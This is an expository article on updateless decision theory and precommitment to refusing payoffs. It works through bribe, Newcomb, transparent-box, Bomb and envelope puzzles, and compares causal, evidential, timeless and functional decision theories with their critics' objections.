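# Is It Rational to Commit in Advance to Refusing Some Payoffs? The Answer of Updateless Decision Theory

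## The small bribe, and the decision theories that judge it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. In textbook problems, the options usually don't depend on what kind of agent is choosing. Harder problems arise when other people can predict how the agent will respond to an offer and tailor the offer accordingly. An agent in that position may gain by committing in advance to refuse small payoffs. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether refusing is still rational once the small payoff is available. It sometimes is under some theories, including updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the internet forum LessWrong.

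Suppose a clerk can move an application to the top of the pile and loses nothing by doing so. An applicant offers the clerk $1. Setting aside the law and the clerk's conscience, one answer is that the clerk should take it, because refusing only loses the dollar. The other answer is that the clerk should refuse, because the clerk's policy affects how much applicants bring. If everyone knows that the clerk accepts anything, nobody has a reason to bring more, whereas some applicants would bring $5 to a clerk known for turning down anything less. On this view, the clerk should be someone who refuses $1, and applicants should be able to see that.

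The two answers conflict only once the dollar is on the desk and the clerk must either take it or refuse it.

### Payoff, utility, policy and precommitment

A payoff is what an outcome gives the agent, in money or points, not counting the effects of being the kind of agent that accepts it. The bribe above is a payoff of $1, even if accepting it changes the size of other bribes. Utility is the number that an agent's preferences give to a whole outcome. On the standard account, a rational agent maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Everyone in this debate keeps expected utility, but they disagree about whether refusing a payoff can raise it and whether to calculate it before or after the offer arrives. A dollar counts as one unit of utility here, to keep the arithmetic simple.

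A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. If bribes come only in sizes of $1 and $5, the clerk has four policies: accept both, accept only the $5, accept only the $1, or refuse both. Under a refusal policy, the agent turns down offers below some level, either always or with some probability.

Precommitment means fixing a later action in advance. The clerk could use an outside device, such as leaving $10 with a colleague who will give the money away if the clerk ever takes less than $5. The clerk could also precommit without a device, by being an agent that will keep to the refusal. People who disagree about most other questions in this area agree that precommitment can be worthwhile. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, gives the example of a blackmailer who threatens only people likely to give in, and argues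 that anyone who can bind themselves beforehand to refuse should do so. People disagree about what someone should do if they face the demand without having used a binding device.

### How four theories choose

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best, given what it has observed. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity to maximize as E(U | do(act), observation). The "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the act is set by an outside intervention while everything it does not cause stays the same. Accepting the $1 on the desk cannot cause the applicant to have brought $5. Accepting is therefore worth 1 and refusing is worth 0, so the clerk accepts. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe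 CDT as the modern academic standard, so accepting is the orthodox answer.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given what it has observed. It maximizes E(U | act, observation), an ordinary conditional expectation with no "do" in it. EDT and CDT lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor (an imagined being, often named Omega, that forecasts choices with high accuracy and acts on the forecast) has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, the opaque box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and both boxes together are worth $11,000, so the agent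 takes only the opaque box. Under CDT, the agent takes both boxes, since nothing it does now can change what is inside them. In the clerk's case, the clerk can already see that the offer is $1, so accepting it provides no further evidence about its size, and the clerk takes the dollar under EDT as well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed timeless decision theory (TDT) and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision computation wherever that computation occurs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows the same number. A predictor with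 an accurate model of an agent resembles the second calculator, and so does a psychological twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Twins who follow CDT each note that defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other does, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Twins who follow TDT treat the choice as one output that appears in two places, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

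UDT shares the idea of choosing an output wherever it occurs, and adds a set of weights on possible worlds that observations never change. Dai described the agent as a program. It receives an input, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent somewhere inside it, and the agent may be unsure which larger program that is. It returns the output that is best across all the candidates, weighted by how much probability each had at the start. In the version that matters most for bribes, the agent scores whole policies:

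EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over every possible world w

Here π is a policy, P(w) is the prior probability of world w (its probability before the agent has observed anything), and U(w, π) is the utility of the outcome in w if π is the agent's policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest EU, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has actually made.

Unusually, the formula has no updating step. An ordinary Bayesian agent that sees a $1 bribe sets the probability of every world without a $1 bribe to zero and rescales the rest. UDT keeps those worlds in the sum. Usually this makes no difference, because the agent's answer to a $1 bribe doesn't affect worlds where nobody offers one, so those worlds add the same amount to every option's total. Dai checked this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent that never updates, but wants its forecasts to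 score well on average over all the orders in which the balls might come out, gives the same forecasts as a Bayesian who updates after each draw.

The difference shows when an agent's answer in one world affects its payoff in another. Dai's example is called counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and the policy of keeping the money is worth $100. A UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing its coin land heads.

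Dai's original rule did not quite match the formula above. In the first version, now UDT1, the agent takes the observation it has made and looks for the best single action in response. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the two versions side by side:

UDT1: EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), for each possible output Y to the input X

UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), for each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs

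Each sum runs over E, the possible histories of the world programs. M is a "mathematical intuition" that gives the probability of a history if the agent returns that output, or follows that mapping. The UDT1.1 agent picks the best mapping before looking at its input, then returns whatever the mapping gives for that input. Dai made the change because UDT1 agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. In an example from the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent that starts out expecting to choose $10 if the coin lands heads may also choose $10 when it lands tails. A UDT1.1 agent compares complete mappings, so it always gets $20. From here on, "UDT" means the version that picks a mapping,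 or policy.

Neither version is a finished algorithm. Dai offered M as a placeholder for a theory of how to reason about what one's own program might output, and six years later Soares and Fallenstein still had no fully satisfactory formal account of such reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several variants in *Understanding Trust* to find when agents keep their properties over time. None of this matters much for the bribe, because the problem specifies how each briber responds to each policy.

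Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's later academic statement of the ideas behind TDT and UDT. All three are called logical decision theories (LDT). MacDermott and colleagues break FDT into two separable parts, updatelessness and a logical notion of cause. An updateless form of CDT, with ordinary physical causes, still defects against the twin, but it leaves the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. When an offer depends on a forecast of the agent's policy, the agent's response depends mostly on updatelessness.

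### When refusing is the better policy

In this illustration, a share r of the people who might bribe the clerk are responsive offerers, whose offer depends on a prediction of the clerk's answer. They offer $5 to a clerk who would refuse anything less, and $1 to a clerk who would take $1. The rest are fixed offerers, who offer $1 whatever the clerk's policy. The predictions are always correct, and the clerk meets one briber.

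| Policy | From a responsive briber | From a fixed briber | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $1 and $5 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Refuse $1, accept $5 | $5 | $0 | $5 × r |
| Accept $1, refuse $5 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Accepting everything yields $1, while refusing anything below $5 yields 5r dollars. So under UDT the clerk refuses the dollar when r is greater than 0.2 and takes it when r is smaller. In general, r must exceed the small offer divided by the large one for the clerk to refuse. If holding out could only raise the bribe from $1 to $1.50, more than two thirds of bribers would have to be responsive for refusing to yield more than accepting. If it could raise the bribe to $100, slightly more than one in a hundred would be enough.

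Refusing low offers loses some money, and the calculation includes that loss. With r at 0.3, a clerk who meets a hundred bribers and refuses low offers collects a total of $150 from thirty of them and sends the other seventy away with their dollars. A clerk who accepts everything collects $100. At an r of 0.1, the refuser would collect only $50. Whether UDT recommends refusing therefore depends on the share of responsive bribers in the clerk's prior.

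The table also shows why it matters that the agent compares whole policies. Suppose r is 0.5 and a UDT1 clerk, considering a $1 offer, assumes that it would refuse $5 too. This assumption is strange, but the UDT1 formula allows it. Refusing the $1 would then earn nothing, so the clerk accepts it. If the clerk accepts $1, its answer to a $5 offer makes no difference, because nobody will ever offer it $5. Changing either answer alone would therefore not earn the clerk more than the $1 it gets from this pair. The UDT1.1 clerk compares all four rows and finds the one worth $2.50.

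Refusing helps the clerk only to the extent that bribers can predict it, so mistaken predictions raise the threshold. Suppose responsive bribers misjudge the clerk with probability e, in either direction. A clerk who accepts everything then sometimes gets $5 by luck, for an expected payoff of 1 + 4re, while the refuser gets 5r(1 − e). Refusing is better when r exceeds 1 / (5 − 9e). At an error rate of 10%, the threshold rises only from 0.2 to about 0.24. But if the bribers are right less than five times in nine, refusing is worse even when all of them are responsive.

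### The dollar already on the desk

Suppose r is 0.5, predictions never fail, and a clerk with the refusal policy sees an offer of $1. A responsive briber would have offered $5, so the clerk knows for certain that this briber is fixed. Refusing will not bring a better offer, and nothing in the problem lets the clerk influence later ones. An agent that updates on what it sees gives responsive bribers a probability of zero, compares $1 with $0, and takes the dollar. A clerk that follows UDT keeps their prior probability of one half, so the refusal policy still scores $2.50 against $1 for accepting, and the clerk refuses.

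A clerk cannot have both by holding out until the offer arrives and then giving in if it is small. That is a policy of accepting $1, and bribers who never err will predict it, so every briber will bring $1. This is awkward for the argument that refusing is pointless, because only a clerk who would refuse the $1 can infer from it that the briber is fixed. A clerk who would take it gets the same offer from both kinds of briber and learns nothing from it. Still, the refusing clerk's inference is sound, and this particular refusal does give up a dollar.

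The conflict is sharper when the agent is asked to pay instead of being offered money. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that trades stocks, and a researcher who can predict the system perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day, and will release it only if confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, a system that follows CDT pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But a designer who followed CDT would build a system that refuses to pay, because the researcher would then not release the virus.

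A defender of CDT can reply that an agent can avoid this conflict by committing early. That works for predictions that people have yet to make. Soares and Fallenstein change the story so that the researcher already has a copy of the system's original code, and the system can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. Under CDT, the system has no reason to do so, because nothing it does now can change the copy. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The clerk could be in the same position if the bribers formed their opinion from last year's records. A clerk who follows CDT would then see no point in leaving $10 with a colleague today. Under UDT, it matters only whether the prediction tracks the clerk's policy, not when the bribers made it.

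Yudkowsky and Soares argue from here to the refusal itself. If precommitting to an act is rational, they hold, then so is predictably behaving as though one had precommitted, and a good theory should not advise its followers to stop using it at the first opportunity. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, states a requirement of this kind exactly, under the name Dynamic Consistency: a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if, at every choice point along the way, it is rational to do what the plan lays down. For a follower of CDT who can settle the matter before any briber makes a prediction, "refuse below $5" is rational to choose and irrational to carry out. Some causal theorists simply accept the mismatch. Yudkowsky and Soares name the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce as holding that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. On that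 view it was rational to become a refuser and it is now irrational to refuse. (The philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit divided over much the same point.)

Both sides agree that refusers in this example average $2.50 and accepters $1, so average earnings do not settle the matter. The causal theorist objects that the $2.50 comes entirely from bribers who bring $5, and the person at the desk is not one of them. Soares and Fallenstein answer that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the one that copies an updating agent's behaviour, so it never does worse by the prior and sometimes does better. That is true, but the causal theorist rejects the prior as the standard once the clerk has seen the dollar. The clerk should refuse the money if the prior is the right standpoint, and take it if the clerk's present knowledge is. The next eight cases test this conflict between the best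 policy beforehand and the best act afterwards, using different sums and offerers who respond to the agent's policy to very different degrees. One of them is the ultimatum game, in which a player can only accept or refuse a proposed share of a fixed sum.

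## Leaving a visible thousand dollars: the transparent Newcomb problem

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent turns down $1,000 rather than the clerk's one dollar. The set-up is the same as in Newcomb's original problem, except that the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and is empty otherwise. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed transparent boxes as early as 1978, and Yudkowsky and Soares take the version used here from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher.

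The predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing the million. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. Because it is sometimes wrong, the agent must also decide what to do if box B is empty, so there are four possible policies.

| On seeing the million | On seeing box B empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
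| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take the $1,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | Leave the $1,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

Leaving the $1,000 next to a visible million is worth about $979,000 more than taking it, whatever the agent would do with an empty box. The agent can therefore decide what to do when it sees the million without knowing what it would do with an empty box, unlike in the clerk's case, where the two answers depended on each other in a way that could trap a UDT1 agent.

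Leaving the thousand has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, because the prize is a thousand times the sum the agent gives up. If the predictor is right with probability p, the best leaving policy is worth 1,000 + 999,000p dollars on average, and always taking both is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The two are equal when p is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%.

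Unlike the clerk, whose refusal policy had achieved nothing with the briber who brought $1, an agent that leaves the $1,000 can see a million dollars that is almost certainly there because of its policy. The agent gives up the $1,000 in the cases where the policy has worked.

### What the four theories recommend

When the agent can see the million in box B, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking box B alone yields $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both, since nothing it does now can empty the box. An EDT agent also takes both, although it would take only the opaque box in the original problem. It can already see what the boxes contain, so its choice gives it no further evidence about their contents. A competent predictor can foresee this, so agents following either theory nearly always find box B empty.

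Under UDT the agent compares the policies in the table and leaves the $1,000. FDT gives the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines its decision procedure producing that output on seeing a full box. The predictor would then probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent imagines an empty box while looking at a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this seems strange, but argue that it is the right thing to imagine when the contents depend on a prediction of what that procedure will do.

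TDT's recommendation is harder to determine. Yudkowsky sketched the theory in a 2009 post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The agent draws a causal graph in which the output of its own computation is a node. It sets that node to each possible output in turn and works out what would follow, given what it knows. If what it knows includes the sight of the million, the million stays in the box whichever output the agent considers, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. But the contents of box B are downstream of the prediction, which is downstream of the computation. An agent that recalculates everything downstream of the node will conclude that the box would probably be empty if it took both, so it will leave the $1,000.

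Yudkowsky's claims for TDT support the second reading. His 2009 post lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that the theory solves. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift in exchange for $1,000, to be paid in the city. Under CDT and EDT, an agent that has reached the city sees nothing to gain by paying, so the driver doesn't believe its promise and leaves it behind. To pay, a TDT agent must treat its safe arrival as dependent on its decision, even though it can see that it has arrived. An agent that can reason this way in the city can also do so in front of the boxes. Readers who describe TDT as a theory that updates on its observations take the first reading. Settling the matter would require the formal version of the procedure, which Yudkowsky's 2010 exposition postpones.

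TDT and UDT clearly differ when the agent observes something that its decision could not have influenced. In counterfactual mugging, the coin does not depend on any computation the agent performs. A TDT agent that sees heads therefore keeps its $100 on either reading, while a UDT agent pays. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his post that TDT did not solve some problems, and that Vladimir Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with their updateless theory.

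### The arguments from precommitment and information

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from precommitment applies to the boxes as it did to the clerk. An agent that follows CDT and hears about the game before the predictor makes its prediction would pay up to $979,010 for a device that forces it to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. An agent that predictably leaves the $1,000 without such a device gets the same result for free and without having to plan ahead.

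The causal theorist replies that buying the device causes the predictor to fill the box, while leaving the $1,000 once the box is full causes only the loss of $1,000. The rationality of binding implies the rationality of leaving only if an act is rational whenever the policy it belongs to is, and the causal theorist denies this. So the argument doesn't refute CDT, but it does show that followers of CDT would pay almost a million dollars to be unable to follow it on this one occasion, which is uncomfortable if CDT is the correct theory of rational choice.

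The argument also appeals to people who have never heard of TDT or UDT. Schwarz describes teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates and finding that few who took one box reasoned as EDT recommends. After some discussion, many of them agreed that they would also leave the $1,000 if both boxes were transparent, because they saw value in being committed to doing so.

Another argument starts from the view, common among economists, that a fully rational agent should never expect to be made worse off by learning something, since it can always ignore what it learns. A follower of EDT would violate this principle by paying up to $979,000 for a blindfold. Blindfolded, it faces the original Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. If it can see the contents, it takes both boxes and expects only $11,000. A UDT agent expects $990,000 blindfolded and $990,010 if it can see. Looking is worth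 $10 to it because it can take the $1,000 in the one case in a hundred where box B is empty.

This is a good argument against EDT, but not against CDT. A follower of CDT takes both boxes and expects $11,000 with or without the blindfold, so it has no reason to buy one. The economists' rule also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent will do with the information. When others do react, avoiding information can be sensible. For example, someone who is known never to open letters is a poor target for blackmail by post. The predictor reacts in this way, so paying for a blindfold isn't obviously irrational. The argument does show that a UDT agent never needs one, as long as the predictor responds only to what the agent would take and not to whether it looks.

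Yudkowsky and Soares also compare this problem with the hitchhiker's. In money terms the two are the same, since in each the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 if a good predictor expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this difference comes from how the problems are presented, because the boxes make the $1,000 vivid, while the hitchhiker's story makes death in the desert vivid and cheating the driver feel like a betrayal. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

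But presentation can sway intuitions in either direction. Schwarz wrote a set of objections to FDT, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In the discussion below it, Schwarz and a reader devised a version with no million dollars and no rescue. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend if she asked, and that she would have paid him only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. Under FDT, Fred hands over the $9, because ending up with $11 is better than being paid $10, even though he already has the whole $20 in his wallet. The structure is the same as before, yet it is hard to feel that Fred makes a mistake if he keeps his money.

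### Bomb

In Drescher's version, an agent that leaves the $1,000 still gets the million. That can change if the predictor instead fills box B when it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing box B *empty*. The best policy is then to leave the $1,000 if box B is empty and take everything if it is full, which is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. One time in a hundred, an agent with this policy finds box B empty, leaves the $1,000, and gets nothing.

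*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, raises the loss in such a case to a slow death. In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect and nobody to deter.

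Under CDT and EDT, the agent pays $100 and lives. MacAskill argues that under FDT it takes Left. This follows from comparing policies. An agent that would take Right on seeing a bomb almost always finds one and pays $100, while an agent that would take Left almost always finds an empty box and pays nothing, and dies only if the predictor errs. If dying this way is as bad as losing $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴, far less than a trillionth of a cent. Paying the $100 would be the better policy only if death were worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, about a trillion years of the world's present output.

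MacAskill takes this as a refutation and says it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent certain of its situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. Leaving $1,000 next to a visible million also violates the principle, but that agent still gets a million dollars, whereas the agent in Bomb dies to save $100. MacAskill adds that the principle could be restated for near-certainty, so it doesn't help to reply that nobody is ever completely certain.

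Defenders of FDT and UDT mostly accept the recommendation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that people who raise this kind of objection don't take seriously that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. If the procedure outputs Left on seeing a bomb, then it almost certainly output Left in the simulation too, and there is no bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* also begins its point-by-point reply to MacAskill with this case. But the agent can see the bomb. The shared procedure explains why agents that take Left so rarely face a bomb, but it doesn't help an agent that does.

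Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, defends the recommendation without denying that the bomb is there. Demski argues that a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it. For Bomb, this includes the predictor's error rate, and therefore all the cases in which the agent finds no bomb. An agent can then be scored over all the cases that the set-up produces. MacAskill describes the problem from the point of view of someone already looking at the bomb, and Demski rejects that starting point. This makes the recommendation consistent, and it also shows that Demski and MacAskill are answering different questions.

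Another commenter on MacAskill's post asked what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, which was free and safe, and the real agent's response to a bomb could not have affected the prediction. The predictor has then made one of her very rare mistakes, and under UDT the agent takes Right and lives. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. Schmied, who recasts these theories as theories of commitment, avoids the ambiguity by stating that the prediction was about exactly this situation, with the bomb in view.

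If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about themselves might reason that taking Right loses a simulation nothing and saves a real person's life. According to the commenter, a UDT agent can't reason this way, because its utility depends on how the history of the world goes, without any marker for which person in it is "me". It therefore treats its copies' interests as its own, which people don't do, or not entirely. Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. The commenter agreed, but said that someone who had made no such commitment could still rationally take Right. So Bomb may be an objection to applying UDT to humans more than to UDT itself.

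### Judging acts and judging policies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT get more utility, and they think this is what makes their other arguments persuasive. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality left her worse off. The critics dispute how Yudkowsky and Soares count utility.

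In the situation where someone has already sent the blackmail, or where the million is already in the box, Schwarz points out, followers of CDT do better than followers of FDT. The advantage of FDT appears only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", and admits to having no proof that this is the better test. (Schwarz also says that followers of CDT do better when box B is empty. That is true if the predictor's question covers the empty box, but in Drescher's version a follower of FDT takes the $1,000 as well.)

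Schwarz's own example is a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the victim. Schwarz calls refusing "insane" because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. One reader objected that FDT does recommend paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. If a refuser still gets blackmailed with probability e and ruin costs L, refusing costs eL in expectation, while someone who always pays and always gets blackmailed loses $1. With ruin at $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a million refusers. The example therefore needs a very reliable blackmailer, but it still stands because, as Schwarz replied, one can always imagine a blackmailer reliable enough.

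Schwarz suggests another way to make an agent resist blackmail: change what it wants. A follower of CDT with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so it refuses, and blackmailers who know this leave it alone. Such an agent turns down a payoff without giving up any utility. One of Schwarz's readers complained that this makes it hard to distinguish an agent's goals from its strategy, and leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. Schwarz also concedes that an agent with pride and a concern for others would still take the visible $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, but doesn't think this matters much, since people practically never meet such a predictor.

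Another objection is that followers of FDT can do worse even over a lifetime. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, having children would make the agent miserable, but the agent has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and it prefers a miserable life to none. So it has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT has none and lives well. One reader replied that the comparison is unfair, because the follower of FDT chooses between a miserable life and no life, while the follower of CDT chooses between a miserable life and a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, but concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. MacAskill and Schwarz object that,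 without one, the restriction may just pick out the problems on which FDT does well.

MacAskill thinks FDT and CDT are theories of different things. CDT is a standard for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure an agent would do best to run, and then judge acts by whether they conform to it. MacAskill proposes keeping the two questions apart and using CDT to answer both, which he calls global CDT. On this view, the right sort of agent to be in the transparent Newcomb problem is one that leaves the $1,000, but the right act is to take it. This preserves most of what people find convincing on each side, but it doesn't give a single answer to someone who faces the boxes and wants one.

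MacAskill also objects to judging a choice by the prior. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill says that judging by the prior would absurdly make avocado the better choice. Demski answers that UDT uses the prior to judge policies. "Eat whichever you turn out to like" scores higher by the prior than "always eat avocado", so a UDT agent eats the hummus. This reply succeeds because nobody made the sandwiches in response to a prediction. In the transparent Newcomb problem and Bomb, by contrast, the predictor responds to what the agent would choose.

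Someone who accepts the policy view still has to say when a prediction depends on the agent's policy. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different algorithms if it means "negative". A recommendation that depended on this would be arbitrary. It could also change with a tiny physical difference, at the point where a mere regularity becomes sophisticated enough to count as a prediction. Demski replies that other theories have these problems too, and that UDT avoids them in single-player games where the set-up specifies what follows from each policy. That covers the boxes in the table, but it helps little with real predictors, because no set-up specifies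 what follows from each policy.

Many real predictors also know very little about the person in front of them. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose 90% of each group follows its tendency, and the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody else. The predictions are right 90% of the time, far above the 50.03% threshold. Yet a Scot who leaves the $1,000 gets $1,000,000, and a Scot who takes it gets $1,001,000. The threshold applies only if a different policy would have led to a different prediction, and here it wouldn't have. MacAskill reports Demski's suggestion that FDT could recommend taking both boxes in such cases. He objects that the theory would then lose much of its original appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But the suggestion is right about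 when to refuse a payoff, because this predictor, though accurate, is a fixed offerer to any individual Scot, who gains nothing by refusing the $1,000.

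## Ten pounds and a sealed envelope: a case where refusing gains nothing

MacAskill's Scots gain nothing by refusing because the predictor knows only their nationality. Refusing can be just as pointless when the predictor knows the individual agent perfectly, as in a puzzle from Stuart Armstrong's 2010 LessWrong post *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*.

An agent receives an envelope from a friend, Alpha, who tossed a coin to decide whether to put £1,000,000 in it or leave it empty. Before the agent can open it, Omega appears. Omega always tells the truth, knows what is in the envelope and has predicted what the agent will do. It offers the agent a £10 note and says that it predicted the agent would refuse the note if and only if the envelope contains the million. The agent keeps the envelope whether or not it takes the £10.

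Omega is only reporting that two facts match, not offering the agent the million for refusing. Omega could not make the statement if it were false, so either it predicted a refusal and the envelope is full, or it predicted acceptance and the envelope is empty. After a reader asked about the envelope, Armstrong clarified that Alpha sends it whether or not Omega turns up.

### The four possible histories

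Suppose Omega's predictions never fail and it appears whenever it can make its statement truthfully. The coin and the agent's policy then determine everything that happens.

| Alpha's coin | Agent who would take the £10 | Agent who would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Million in the envelope | Omega stays away: £1,000,000 | Omega appears, agent refuses: £1,000,000 |
| Nothing in the envelope | Omega appears, agent accepts: £10 | Omega stays away: £0 |
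| Expected payoff | £500,005 | £500,000 |

If Omega appears with probability q instead of every time it could, the taker's advantage shrinks from £5 to £5 × q, but it never becomes a disadvantage.

Suppose there are a thousand takers and a thousand refusers, and the coin lands each way equally often. Five hundred people in each group get the million. Omega visits the refusers with full envelopes and the takers with empty ones, so everyone who refuses the £10 in front of Omega gets the million, and everyone who accepts it gets only £10. But five hundred takers also get the million without meeting Omega, and nobody sees the five hundred refusers with empty envelopes, because Omega doesn't visit them either.

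Vladimir Nesov, who gave this solution in the discussion below the post, compared refusing to selling lottery winners the dietary supplement one takes oneself. More of the people who take the supplement would then be lottery winners, but it wouldn't help anyone win. Nesov also wrote out the payoff of each policy. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

V(t) = 1,000,000 × A + 10 × t × O(t, A)

Here A is 1 if the envelope is full and 0 if it is empty, t is 1 for a taker and 0 for a refuser, and O is 1 if Omega appears to an agent with that policy and that envelope. Only the second term contains t, and that term is never negative and is zero for a refuser. Taking the note is therefore at least as good as refusing it however the coin landed, so the result holds even if the coin is biased.

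### What the theories recommend

A CDT agent takes the £10 because taking it cannot change what is in the sealed envelope. A UDT agent takes it because that policy has an expected value £5 higher under the prior. An EDT agent refuses. Given that Omega has appeared and made its statement, the envelope certainly holds £1,000,000 if the agent refuses and is certainly empty if it accepts, so refusing is better news by £999,990. In the transparent Newcomb problem, by contrast, the EDT agent took the visible $1,000 and the UDT agent left it.

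Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, object that EDT uses Pr(K | A), the probability of a fact K given the act A, even when A cannot influence K. If K is "the envelope is full", Pr(K | A) is 1 for refusing and 0 for accepting. David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the complaint fits this case well. Even the EDT agent would agree before Omega appears, because being disposed to accept is not yet evidence about the coin. At that point it would pay up to £5 for a device that forced it to accept.

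TDT has more difficulty here, particularly if Alpha uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, as Armstrong also allows. Armstrong adapted the puzzle from Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, which returns to the transparent boxes. This time the predictor fills box B if exactly one of two things is true: the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, or a certain digit of pi, too distant for the agent to calculate, is zero. Suppose the agent will also gain $1 billion if the digit is zero, and it sees the million in box B. If it takes both boxes, it can deduce that the digit is zero. A TDT agent that treats everything it can deduce from its output as depending on that output will take both boxes to make a digit of pi zero, which is absurd.

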